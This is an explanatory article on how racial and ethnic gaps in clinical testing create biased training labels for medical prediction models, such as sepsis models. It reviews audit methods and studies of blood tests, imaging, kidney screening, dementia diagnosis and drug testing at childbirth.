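# Racial and ethnic disparities in clinical testing and diagnosis as a source of bias in medical machine learning

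## How a clinical test becomes a training label

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Hospitals use them, for example, to decide which emergency department patients need attention first. Developers train a model on the electronic records of past patients. For each patient, they supply features, such as age, temperature and blood pressure, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model should learn to predict, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible.

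Most labels exist only because a clinician ordered a test. Without the test, the disease can go unrecorded. If clinicians test patients of one racial or ethnic group less often than equally sick patients of another, more of the first group's illness is missing from the data. A model trained on those data can then underestimate how sick that group's patients are. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) formally defined this problem in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*.

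### From symptom to label

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. No single test confirms it, which *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025) lists among the main obstacles to building sepsis models. Developers therefore determine afterward who had sepsis, using records of patients' care. The most important item in those records is the blood culture, a test in which laboratory staff incubate a patient's blood and check whether microbes grow.

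Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a fever. A clerk records her race and ethnicity, and a nurse takes her temperature and pulse. A doctor then decides whether to order a blood culture, a decision that does not depend on fever alone. *The Diagnostic Utility of Fever in Patients With Suspected Sepsis* (2024) reports that clinicians ordered a culture for about a third of patients with a documented fever and for 10% of those without one.

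A blood culture will probably grow nothing, even if the patient has sepsis. *Revisiting factors associated with blood culture positivity* (2022) analysed one hospital's cultures from March 2020 and found that 26.5% were positive among patients with a sepsis diagnosis, compared with 11.9% among other patients. A definition that required a positive culture would miss many septic patients, and the usual definitions count the order instead. A typical example is the Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the 2025 review *Sepsis in silico*, it requires a blood culture order, four days of qualifying antimicrobial drugs and at least one sign of organ dysfunction.

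*Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (2025) describes how one team turned a definition of this kind into a training label. The team labeled a patient as having sepsis if the record showed a blood culture order, intravenous antibiotics on four of seven consecutive days, and a discharge diagnosis code for organ dysfunction. The antibiotic order had to follow the culture order within 72 hours, or the culture order had to follow the antibiotic order within 24 hours. The team dated the onset of sepsis to the first of the two orders, so the onset time in the training data is also determined by when a clinician acted.

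Now suppose the doctor takes the woman's fever for influenza and sends her home without a culture. She may well have sepsis, but without an order she cannot meet the definition. The builders' software therefore labels her "no sepsis", the same label it gives a patient whose doctors tested for sepsis and ruled it out. The common practice of labelling every untested patient as free of the disease is called the untested-as-negative rule. Some builders apply it openly, by filling in a negative wherever a test result is missing. In sepsis, it tends to be applied implicitly, through the definition. Chang summarised the rule as "no test = no diagnosis" in *Measuring and Mitigating the Impact of Biases in Laboratory Testing*, a talk for the US National Institutes of Health.

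A model builder could try to avoid cultures by using the diagnosis codes that hospital staff assign to each stay, largely for billing, but codes have their own distortions. In the United States, they suggested that sepsis was becoming more common and less deadly, while a definition based on clinical data from over 400 facilities showed stable incidence and outcomes from 2009 to 2014. The CDC (2018) attributes the discrepancy to growing awareness of sepsis, coding bias and financial incentives. Moving from codes to clinical data made sense for surveillance, but it made the label depend more on the decision to test.

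Order-based labels also produce false positives, since an order shows only that a clinician suspected disease. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (2022), clinicians recorded their judgments of critically ill patients over time. The record included a blood culture order in 18.3% of cases where they judged that the patient had neither sepsis nor a general inflammatory response. Also requiring several days of antibiotics and a sign of organ failure removes some of these false positives, but a patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured is still labeled negative.

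A national shortage of blood culture bottles in 2024 showed how much recorded disease depends on test ordering. In response, two University of Pennsylvania hospitals limited doctors to one culture set per patient per day. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* (Ladines-Lim, Van and colleagues, 2026) compares the bloodstream infections recorded before, during and after the limit. Its totals work out to about 5.8 episodes per 1,000 patient-days before the limit, 4.1 during it and 4.8 afterwards. Some of the drop probably reflects fewer contaminated samples, and only the declines in streptococci and gram-negative bacteria were statistically significant. But a bottle shortage is unlikely to have prevented infections, so it is more likely that patients were about as sick as before and the laboratory detected fewer of their infections.

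A sepsis label that requires a blood culture order fails where cultures are always scarce. *Baseline study for improving diagnostic stewardship at secondary health care facilities* reports that staff at two Nigerian facilities requested a blood culture for 80 of 2,924 patients with suspected sepsis. Requiring an order there would label at least 2,844 of those patients free of sepsis. The problem extends beyond infections. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of receiving a urine albumin test, which detects kidney damage, within six months. Kidney disease in people without diabetes is therefore more likely to go unrecorded.

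### Why builders accept the rule

The alternatives are expensive or limiting. Doctors could read each chart and judge who was really sick, but few teams can pay for that across hundreds of thousands of admissions. Developers could also train only on patients who had the test, but that discards most of the data. A sepsis model has to rate every patient who arrives, and Chang and colleagues report that developers worry a model trained this way would apply only to the small fraction whom clinicians test.

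Doctors choose whom to test partly on information the model never receives, such as how ill a patient looks, so tested patients can differ from untested patients with identical features. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained heart-disease models only on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization. The models predicted later cardiac events worse than chance among untested patients.

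Labeling untested patients as negative produces few errors where clinicians test nearly everyone who might be sick, because almost all the untested patients are healthy. The errors increase with the share of sick patients who go untested, and the labels become racially or ethnically biased when that share differs between groups.

### Notation and causal diagram

Five quantities are enough to describe the problem:

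- **x**: the patient's features, such as age, vital signs and past illnesses
- **a**: the patient's group, here 0 or 1
- **t**: 1 if a clinician tested the patient, 0 if not
- **y**: 1 if the patient truly has the disease, 0 if not
- **ỹ**: the recorded label, equal to y × t

The product in the last line expresses the untested-as-negative rule. A tested patient (t = 1) gets the true label, and an untested patient (t = 0) gets a zero whether or not they are sick. The only labeling errors are therefore sick patients labeled healthy. This assumes a perfectly accurate test. If the test is imperfect and less accurate in one group, Chang and colleagues redefine t as "tested, with a correct result", and the rest of the argument still holds.

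Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, explain the causal diagram using the example of an emergency-room patient. Each arrow means that one quantity influences another. An arrow runs from the patient's characteristics (x) to whether she has the disease (y). Arrows also run from x and from her group (a) to the testing decision (t), because the doctor decides whether to test based on the patient's condition but may also be influenced by her group. Both y and t have arrows to the recorded label. A link joins a and x because groups can differ in age, income or existing illness.

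The arrow from group (a) to testing (t) represents a double standard in testing, without which there would be no group bias of this kind. Chang and Wiens draw no arrow from a to disease (y), which means they assume that two patients with the same features have the same risk of disease whatever their group. This is a strong assumption because, for example, heart attack symptoms can differ between women and men. The 2022 paper also analyzes the case in which the arrow from a to y exists.

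### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Statisticians call a value censored when something hides it from view. Disparate censorship is a difference between groups in the share of patients tested, so that true disease status is hidden at different rates:

P(t = 1 | a = 0) ≠ P(t = 1 | a = 1)

Undertesting is a lower chance of being tested than another group has at the same level of disease risk. Write r for a patient's risk given her features, and P₀ and P₁ for probabilities within each group. Clinicians undertest group 1 relative to group 0 if

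∫ max(0, P₀(t = 1 | r) − P₁(t = 1 | r)) dr > 0

This measure adds up, across all levels of risk, how far group 1's chance of a test falls below group 0's, counting zero wherever it does not. Extra testing at one level of risk cannot cancel a shortfall at another. Each group can therefore be undertested relative to the other, one among its mild cases and the other among its severe ones.

Either condition can occur without the other. In an example with two groups of 10,000 patients each, 1,000 patients in group 0 and 3,000 in group 1 are at high risk, and the rest are at low risk.

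| Share of patients whom clinicians test | Tests in group 0 | Tests in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups: 80% at high risk, 10% at low risk | 1,700 (17%) | 3,100 (31%) |
| Group 0 as above; group 1: 45% at high risk, 5% at low risk | 1,700 (17%) | 1,700 (17%) |

The first row shows disparate censorship without undertesting. Clinicians apply the same standard to both groups, and group 1 gets more tests because more of its members are at high risk. In the second row, the overall testing rates are identical, but patients in group 1 are only about half as likely to be tested as patients in the other group at the same level of risk. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would flag the first case and miss the undertesting in the second.

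Chang and colleagues found lower rates of several common tests among Black than among White patients at one hospital, but they did not take this raw gap as proof of undertesting. Even when a group is undertested, the labels are unharmed if everyone who missed a test was healthy, because no case of disease is lost.

### What the missing tests do to the labels

In a new example, two groups of 10,000 patients each include 1,000 who are truly sick. Testing finds 600 of the sick patients in group 0 and 450 in group 1. Under the untested-as-negative rule, everyone else counts as healthy.

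| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Sick patients whom testing finds | 600 | 450 |
| Recorded prevalence | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Sick patients with a healthy label | 400 | 550 |

True prevalence is 10% in both groups, but recorded prevalence in the training data is a quarter lower in group 1. Recorded prevalence is true prevalence multiplied by the share of sick patients whom clinicians test, which gives 10% × 45% = 4.5% in group 1 and 10% × 60% = 6% in the other group. The number of tests healthy patients receive does not affect recorded prevalence.

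A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would assign an average risk of 6.0% to group 0 and 4.5% to group 1. Both estimates are too low, group 1's by more, but checking the model against the records would not reveal the error because the same cases are missing there. A clinician who relied on the model could end up testing group 1 even less.

The model can reproduce the gap only if its inputs distinguish the groups, through either the race field or other features that differ between them. If the two groups had identical features, the model's average prediction would be 5.25% for both. This is one reason unequal testing does not always lead to unequal model errors.

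### Where the idea came from

Medical researchers knew of a version of this problem decades before anyone trained a model on hospital records. They measure how well a cheap test works by comparing it with a definitive one, but doctors tend to give the definitive test only to patients whose cheap test result was worrying. The 2008 paper *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of prostate cancer, for which doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is above a threshold. Suppose 100 men have the cancer, 70 with high PSA and 30 with low, and doctors biopsy all of the 70 but only 3 of the 30. Researchers who studied only the biopsied men would conclude that the PSA test detects 70 of 73 cancers, or 96%, when it actually detects 70%.

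In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can look better than it is unless researchers establish the true diagnosis independently of the test's interpretation. They thought this and similar precautions might have prevented the early enthusiasm for two tests that later disappointed. In 1983 Begg and Greenes proposed a statistical correction for what became known as verification bias. It takes the disease rate among verified patients with a given test result and applies it to unverified patients with the same result. This works if doctors chose whom to verify using only recorded information. Researchers still need this correction because test results can still affect who gets verified. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (2026), 71% of hospital patients who tested positive for hidden blood in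 the stool had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those who tested negative.

Computer scientists encountered this problem in bail decisions, where a judge can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only by releasing that defendant. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* as one in which labels exist only for the people whom an earlier human decision selected. They studied how to compare an algorithm with judges when the judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

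Disparate censorship, a term introduced in 2022, is a special case of selective labels in which the chance of being tested differs between groups and dataset builders label untested patients as negative. Researchers studying bail decisions know that the outcome for a jailed defendant is missing, but in a sepsis dataset nothing distinguishes an untested patient's assumed label from one based on a test result.

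### What "race" and "ethnicity" mean in a hospital record

Analysts need to know each patient's group to measure whether testing differs by group, but hospital records are an unreliable source of this information. US hospitals have long recorded race and ethnicity in separate fields. The race field has categories such as White, Black or African American, Asian, and American Indian or Alaska Native, while the ethnicity field records only whether the patient is Hispanic or Latino. Race and ethnicity are social categories, and Chang and colleagues caution against treating such categories as inherent or fixed traits.

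Patients' race and ethnicity are usually recorded at registration. Ideally the clerk asks the patient, but *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (2026) describes clerks who judged by appearance and places where "other" became a catch-all. It also cites a comparison of records with patients' own reports. The records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients, and rarely listed other patients as Black or Hispanic.

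The accuracy of recorded race and ethnicity varies widely between institutions. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the records of 4,333 participants with what parents reported. Recorded race matched exactly in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the health system, and ethnicity in 65% to 95%. A much smaller survey of 117 patients at an academic medical center, *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (2023), found disagreement for only 13% on race and 6% on ethnicity. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its error rate matches another hospital's or its state's. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (2023) found that wrong entries in Florida changed statewide rates of severe maternal complications little for most groups, but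 appeared to lower the rates measured at individual hospitals, especially for Hispanic patients.

Errors in recorded race usually make a testing gap look smaller than it is. Suppose clinicians test 20% of 10,000 Black patients and 30% of 10,000 White patients, and the race field has the same error rates as in the comparison above, with 29.1% of Black patients recorded as non-Black and 1.2% of other patients recorded as Black. The misclassified Black patients lower the testing rate of the group recorded as non-Black. The analyst measures rates of about 20.2% and 27.7%, so a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7.6. This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to testing. If they are concentrated among certain patients, such as those too ill to answer a clerk's questions, the measured gap can be too small or too large.

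## Comparing how often similar patients are tested

To detect undertesting, an auditor needs to compare patients at the same risk of disease, but hospital records hold only rough signs of that risk, such as age, symptoms and vital signs. The usual approach is therefore to compare patients who look alike in the record and see whether clinicians tested one group less often. It takes five steps:

1. Choose the cohort and the test. The cohort should contain everyone whom a clinician could have tested, and the test should be the one that produces the model's label.
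2. Compute each group's raw testing rate, which is the share of visits that included the test.
3. Choose the characteristics on which patients must be alike.
4. Compare testing rates again among patients who are alike.
5. Repeat the comparison with other characteristics, within subgroups and with one visit per patient, and report every version.

Emergency department patients make a good cohort because nobody has selected them for care beforehand and they rarely choose their doctor. People who have already been diagnosed are less suitable, since most of them were diagnosed only because they were tested.

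Exact matching pairs each visit by a Black patient with a visit by a White patient who has identical values on every chosen characteristic. Unmatched visits are dropped, and each added characteristic leaves more visits unmatched. Propensity-score matching avoids much of this loss. The analyst fits a model that estimates the probability that a patient is Black (the propensity score) from the other characteristics, then pairs Black and White patients with similar scores. In an example from Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025), Black patients are more often female, so visits by female patients get a higher score, and matching on the score makes the proportion of female patients similar in the two groups. The method can handle hundreds of characteristics, but two paired patients may still differ on any one of them.

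Regression keeps every visit and estimates the difference between groups with the other characteristics held constant, usually as an odds ratio. The odds of a test are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 0.82 for Black relative to White patients means that Black patients' odds of being tested are 18% lower. The difference in percentage points is smaller. If clinicians test 50% of White patients, an odds ratio of 0.82 means that they test about 45% of similar Black patients.

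### Matching on too little and on too much

Raw testing rates reflect differences in medical need as well as differences in treatment. If a hospital's White patients are older than its Black patients, they will have more blood tests because they need more, and an auditor who matched patients on sex alone would mistake the gap for undertesting of Black patients.

Adding characteristics removes such differences, but it can also remove the bias the auditor is looking for. One such characteristic is the triage score, a rating from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) that a nurse assigns shortly after a patient arrives. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients come to an emergency department, and in each group 500 are severely ill and 500 are mildly ill. Nurses rate all 500 severely ill White patients as urgent, but only 400 of the severely ill Black patients. They rate everyone else as non-urgent.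 Doctors then test 80% of urgent patients and 20% of the others, whatever their race.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 500 | 400 |
| Tests among urgent patients | 400 | 320 |
| Tests among non-urgent patients | 100 | 120 |
| Share tested | 50% | 44% |

Clinicians tested one group less than the other, although the two groups were equally ill. An auditor who matched patients on the score would find no gap, because patients with the same score have the same chance of a test.

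Nurses seem to rate Black patients as less urgent than similar White patients. *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* (2022) matched visits at a hospital in St. Paul, Minnesota, on sex, age band, complaint, insurance, arrival time and whether any vital sign was abnormal. Nurses gave one of the three more urgent scores to 59.8% of Black patients and 67.0% of White patients. The researchers considered the score highly subjective, so they treated it as an outcome instead of matching on it.

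Leaving the score out can also distort the comparison, because the nurse has seen the patient and part of the difference in scores may reflect a real difference in illness. Researchers can therefore run the comparison both with and without the score. If nurses underrate how sick Black patients are and White patients also arrive somewhat sicker, the true gap lies between the gap measured with the score, which is too small, and the gap measured without it, which is too large.

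Patients with the same triage score can also be treated differently. In *Identifying Patient Subpopulations with Significant Race-Sex Differences in Emergency Department Disposition Decisions*, Lin, Argon and colleagues (2024) studied 93,987 adults with a triage score of 3 at three emergency departments in the southeastern United States. After adjustment for age, complaint, insurance, other illnesses and crowding, Black women had the lowest odds of hospital admission at all three departments, and White men had the highest. Either doctors treated similar patients differently, or a score of 3 covers patients who are not very similar.

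Matching patients on recorded illnesses can hide bias in testing, because those records depend on past testing. A patient whom doctors have rarely tested has few recorded illnesses, so matching can pair a sick patient with a healthy one. Adjusting for past care can also hide bias when minority patients are tested more. *Incidence of Newborn Drug Testing and Variations by Birthing Parent Race* found that the odds of a drug test were 2.72 times as high for newborns of Black parents as for those of White parents. The ratio fell to 1.31 after adjustment for variables that included whether the parent had had a drug test during pregnancy. If clinicians order those earlier tests unequally by race, adjusting for them hides part of the disparity.

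Matching patients on their final diagnosis is even riskier, because the diagnosis can depend on whether they were tested. A child whose ultrasound shows appendicitis is diagnosed with it, while a child with the same illness who has no ultrasound may be diagnosed only with "abdominal pain". An auditor who matched on diagnosis would not compare these two children. Broad categories such as "digestive conditions" reduce this problem because they include both diagnoses.

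In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2026), Coggan, Bischops and colleagues show how much a result can depend on which characteristics researchers adjust for. They analyzed 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston from 2019 to 2024, using propensity scores built from about 300 variables. The table gives the odds of admission relative to White children at three levels of adjustment.

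| | No adjustment | Adjusted for background and medical history | Also adjusted for details of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Hispanic children | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Asian children | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The visit details include the complaint and vital signs, which an auditor should account for, but they also include the triage score and current diagnoses. In the same data, Black and Hispanic children had about 30% lower odds than comparable White children of receiving a triage score of 2, the second most urgent. Adjusting for the visit details may therefore hide part of the disparity in testing, leaving the ratios in the last column too close to 1.

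### Blood tests at two teaching hospitals

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) is the largest matched comparison of laboratory testing. It covers adult emergency visits at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2011 to 2019 and at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor from 2015 to 2022. The Boston records belong to MIMIC-IV, a public dataset that many teams use to train clinical models, so a testing gap there can end up in models built elsewhere. The study included only visits by Black and White patients and excluded psychiatric visits, in which doctors order few laboratory tests. That left 336,824 visits in Boston (27% by Black patients) and 541,310 in Michigan (19% by Black patients).

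Before matching, White patients received six of the seven tests more often than Black patients. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits. Blood cultures and metabolic panels, which measure salts, blood sugar and kidney function, were also significantly more common for White patients, and the results in Michigan were similar. Doctors also admitted White patients more often than Black patients (50.9% vs. 35.9% in Boston and 37.9% vs. 29.8% in Michigan).

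These raw gaps agree with those Chang and colleagues reported in 2022 from 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. They also found a gap for chest X-rays.

White patients in the 2024 study also had a median age nine years higher than Black patients and, on average, more urgent triage scores. Where possible, the researchers therefore paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit to the same hospital, matching on age, sex, complaint and triage score. They did not match on characteristics such as past use of health care, which might themselves reflect bias. The table shows the matched results as gaps in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means that White patients were tested more often.

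| | White, Boston | Black, Boston | Gap, Boston | Gap, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

In Boston, matching removed about four-fifths of the gap between how often White and Black patients had blood counts. The rate among White patients fell from 69.6% to 63.0% as older and more urgent cases dropped out, while the rate among Black patients barely changed. Differences in age, sex, complaint and triage score therefore explained most of the raw gap, although some of the difference in triage scores may itself be due to bias.

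The gap in blood cultures is the smallest in percentage points, at 0.9, but cultures are uncommon, so Black patients had 8% to 9% fewer of them than matched White patients. The relative gap in blood counts is under 3%. For a sepsis model, the culture gap matters most because the model's labels usually depend on a culture order.

Doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, when they suspect a heart attack. White patients had more troponin tests in the unmatched comparison but fewer in the matched one. An auditor therefore can't measure the gap for one test and assume it applies to the others. The remaining three tests were brain natriuretic peptide (for heart failure), d-dimer (for blood clots) and arterial blood gas. None showed a significant gap between matched patients at both hospitals.

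Matching also shrank the gap in admissions without closing it. In Boston, doctors admitted 37.7% of matched White patients and 35.0% of matched Black patients, and the difference in Michigan was also significant. Since admitted patients tend to have more tests, admission explains part of the testing gap. Some testing gaps narrowed when the researchers looked separately at admitted and discharged patients. But admission decisions also differed by race, so the narrower gaps do not show that testing was fair.

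Exact matching excluded most of the data. The matched groups contained 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan, which Chang gives as 28.0% and 26.1% of the total. Losing White patients' visits was unavoidable, because there were far more of them than Black patients' visits. It is more worrying that 49% of Black patients' visits in Boston and 31% in Michigan had no match. One likely reason is that the researchers matched complaints as staff had typed them, ignoring only capital letters and word order. The St. Paul researchers sorted complaints into 49 categories and kept 82% of Black patients' visits, but the patients they paired had less similar problems. The Black patients left unmatched in St. Paul were older and more often male. If the same is true in Boston and Michigan, the matched results are least informative about older Black patients, who are among those most at risk of sepsis.

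To check whether the triage score was hiding bias, the researchers matched patients again without it. The results were similar. White patients still had more blood counts, metabolic panels and blood cultures, and Black patients still had more troponin tests. These hospitals may still have biased scoring like that in the example above, but it does not explain the pattern. The gaps in blood counts, metabolic panels and troponin tests also appeared among men and women separately.

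The researchers did not match on patients' other illnesses, which could explain the remaining gaps. Both hospitals are also academic centers that may not represent ordinary care. A gap between matched patients also doesn't show which group received the right number of tests. White patients may have received too many. Stempniak's *White patients undergo higher rates of diagnostic imaging in the ED* reports that Ellenbogen and colleagues raised this possibility about imaging.

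*Accounting for bias in medical data*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, reports testing rates "up to 4.5%" higher for White patients than for similar Black patients. The safer figure to cite is 2.0 percentage points, the paper's largest overall matched gap in that direction, which was for blood counts in Michigan.

### Imaging in children's emergency departments

Gaps in imaging are wider, at least among children. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Diagnostic Imaging* (Marin, Rodean and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 13.1 million visits to 44 US children's hospitals from 2016 to 2019. White children had at least one X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI scan in 33.5% of visits, Hispanic children in 26.1% and Black children in 24.1%.

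The researchers then used regression to adjust for age, sex, insurance, hospital, chronic conditions, admission, broad diagnosis category and several other characteristics. Black and Hispanic children still had lower odds of imaging than White children, with odds ratios of 0.82 and 0.87. Given the White imaging rate of 33.5%, those ratios correspond to rates of about 29% for Black children and 30% for Hispanic children. Roughly half of the raw gap remained after adjustment, a much larger share than in the adult blood tests.

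The gap varied by type of scan. For ultrasound, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 for Black children and 0.86 for Hispanic children, while for X-rays it was about 0.9 for both. The results were almost the same for children with public and private insurance. The obvious weakness in the adjustment is illness severity, because the database has no triage scores that the researchers could use to match patients. As a partial check, they repeated the analysis for children who were sent home, a group with fewer severe cases. The odds ratios were slightly lower than in the full analysis, at 0.79 for Black children and 0.84 for Hispanic children.

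Testing gaps also vary between hospitals. *Analysis of Racial and Ethnic Diversity of Population Served and Imaging Used* covered more than 12 million visits to 38 children's hospitals and found larger gaps in imaging between Black and White children at hospitals with a higher share of minority patients. An auditor who has only the national average could therefore badly misjudge a particular hospital.

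In the more recent Boston data, Coggan and colleagues found lower odds of imaging for Hispanic children after full adjustment (odds ratio 0.78). The estimate for Black children was similar (0.83) but not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For laboratory tests, the odds ratio was 0.97 for both groups, and neither difference was significant.

That null result contradicts the adult study less directly than it might seem. The researchers measured whether a child had any laboratory tests, so they could have missed a gap in a particular test. They also had only results that came back during the visit, which probably excludes most blood cultures because microbes usually need many hours to grow. And the full adjustment included triage scores, which were already less urgent for Black and Hispanic children.

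### Urine albumin tests for kidney disease

Testing rates for kidney disease are low for everyone. Guidelines recommend a yearly urine albumin test for people with diabetes and at least one test for people with high blood pressure. *Underutilization of albuminuria screening in adults with diabetes mellitus or hypertension* (2025) combined 30 studies covering more than 29 million such patients. It estimated that about 22% had the test when one large US dataset dominated the calculation, and 49% when the studies were weighted more equally. The second estimate has a confidence interval from 7% to 93%, so it is a poor guide to the testing rate at any particular clinic.

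In comparisons of similar patients, minority patients often have more tests than White patients. *Trends in Chronic Kidney Disease Care in the US*, which covers 2012 to 2019, found that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients had higher odds of urine albumin testing than White patients. Adjusting for demographic and clinical characteristics weakened most of these differences but did not remove them.

*Fulfillment and Validity of the Kidney Health Evaluation Measure* looked instead at people with diabetes and measured the share who completed a kidney evaluation, which combines the urine test with a blood test of kidney function. Completion was highest among Asian patients (43% to 48%), followed by Hispanic patients (35% to 48%), White patients (32% to 37%) and Black patients (30% to 36%).

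The two studies agree about Asian and Hispanic patients, but Black patients were tested more often than White patients in one and less often in the other. The studies also differ in whom they include. A cohort of people with known kidney disease leaves out those who are undiagnosed, and if Black patients are more often undiagnosed, the cohort will overstate how well clinicians test them. The diabetes cohort does not have this particular flaw, although diagnosing diabetes also depends on a test.

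Black and Hispanic Americans have higher rates of diabetes and advanced kidney disease than White Americans, so even equal testing rates would suggest that Black and Hispanic patients are undertested.

### Timeliness of dementia diagnosis

Dementia researchers can measure who is ill without relying on doctors, an advantage most auditors lack. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey, tests the memory and thinking of older adults whether or not anyone suspects a problem. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026) searched the Medicare claims of 3,429 participants aged 65 or over whom the survey data classified as having dementia, to see whether they had been diagnosed. It counted a diagnosis as timely if a clinician recorded it between three years before and one year after the interview that first indicated dementia.

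After adjustment for demographics and health conditions, the odds of a timely diagnosis were 0.71 times as high for Black participants as for White participants (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.89), and 0.61 times as high for Hispanic participants (0.44 to 0.85). Both intervals are wide, but neither includes 1, which would mean equal odds. This measures undertesting more directly than any matched comparison of test orders, because everyone in the cohort appears to have the disease. The main weakness is that people with less schooling tend to score lower on cognitive tests, so the survey may count some of them as having dementia when they do not. Doctors would be right not to diagnose those people, but the lack of a diagnosis in their claims would exaggerate the gap.

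*Examine Race/Ethnicity Disparities in Perception, Intention, and Screening of Dementia* summarizes a 2021 study by Tsoy and colleagues of 10,472 Medicare patients in California with a first diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a less severe stage that often precedes dementia. The diagnosis came at the milder stage for 23.3% of White patients, 18.3% of Black patients, 15.8% of Hispanic patients and 12.3% of Asian patients. In the researchers' statistical model, the rate was lower than that of White patients by 11.0 percentage points for Asian patients, 6.6 for Hispanic patients and 5.6 for Black patients. Everyone in the study eventually received a diagnosis, so these figures measure delay and leave out people whom doctors never diagnosed.

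*Research on dementia and inequalities in care and support* (2026) reviews work from the United Kingdom in which Asian patients were less likely than White patients to have a dementia diagnosis and Black patients were more likely to have one. Dementia is also more common in the UK's Black population, and the researchers concluded that the higher diagnosis rate reflects only some of the extra cases, so Black patients may be underdiagnosed even though their recorded rate is higher. Black and Asian patients also had lower cognitive scores at diagnosis than White patients, which suggests that doctors found their dementia later.

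### Drug tests at childbirth

Hospitals in the United States often test women's urine for drugs around childbirth, and they usually test Black women more. A test can harm the patient. In Missouri, for example, hospitals must report a positive result for an illegal or nonprescribed substance to child protective services.

Jarlenski, Shroff and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Race With Urine Toxicology Testing Among Pregnant Patients*, studied 37,860 patients who gave birth in one Pennsylvania health system. Staff questioned every patient about drug use, and a written policy listed the grounds for a urine test, including a recent history of substance use and few prenatal visits. Staff tested 25% of Black patients and 10% of White patients. Black patients more often had a recorded history of substance use, mostly cannabis, so the researchers adjusted for that history and for most of the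 policy's other grounds. Among patients with no such history, the estimated chance of a test was 6.9% for Black patients and 4.7% for White patients. Among patients with a history, the estimates were 76.4% and 68.7%. The gap persisted even though the same policy covered everyone, and Black patients were no more likely to test positive.

Disparities in testing can also depend on when patients are tested. *A Retrospective Cohort Study of Disparities in Urine Drug Testing* (Ganetsky, Yates and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,240 births at a New Jersey medical center that had no formal testing policy. During pregnancy, clinicians tested 53% of Black, 51% of Hispanic, 22% of White and 18% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients. After adjustment, the odds of testing for Black patients were 2.09 times those for White patients, while the odds ratios for Hispanic patients (1.31) and Asian or Pacific Islander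 patients (1.04) were not significant. Tests performed only at delivery did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, so an audit limited to those tests would have missed the disparity.

The researchers' model allowed the effect of race to vary with insurance and with past substance use disorder, so the figure of 2.09 applies to patients who had neither Medicaid (the public insurance program for people with low incomes) nor a history of the disorder. For patients with Medicaid and no history of the disorder, the figure calculated from the model is about 1.2. Most of the disparity that remained after adjustment was therefore among better-insured women.

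At a hospital in St. Louis, the gap in urine drug testing between Black and White labor and delivery patients nearly disappeared after a policy change in October 2022. The hospital stopped accepting cannabis use alone, or limited prenatal care, as a reason for a test, and began requiring clinicians to select an approved reason when ordering one. *Racial Equity in Urine Drug Screening Policies in Labor and Delivery* (Azimi, Trammel and colleagues, 2025) compared the 16 months before the change with the 16 months after. Testing fell from 23.2% to 4.5% of Black patients and from 11.1% to 3.6% of White patients, and the remaining difference was not significant.

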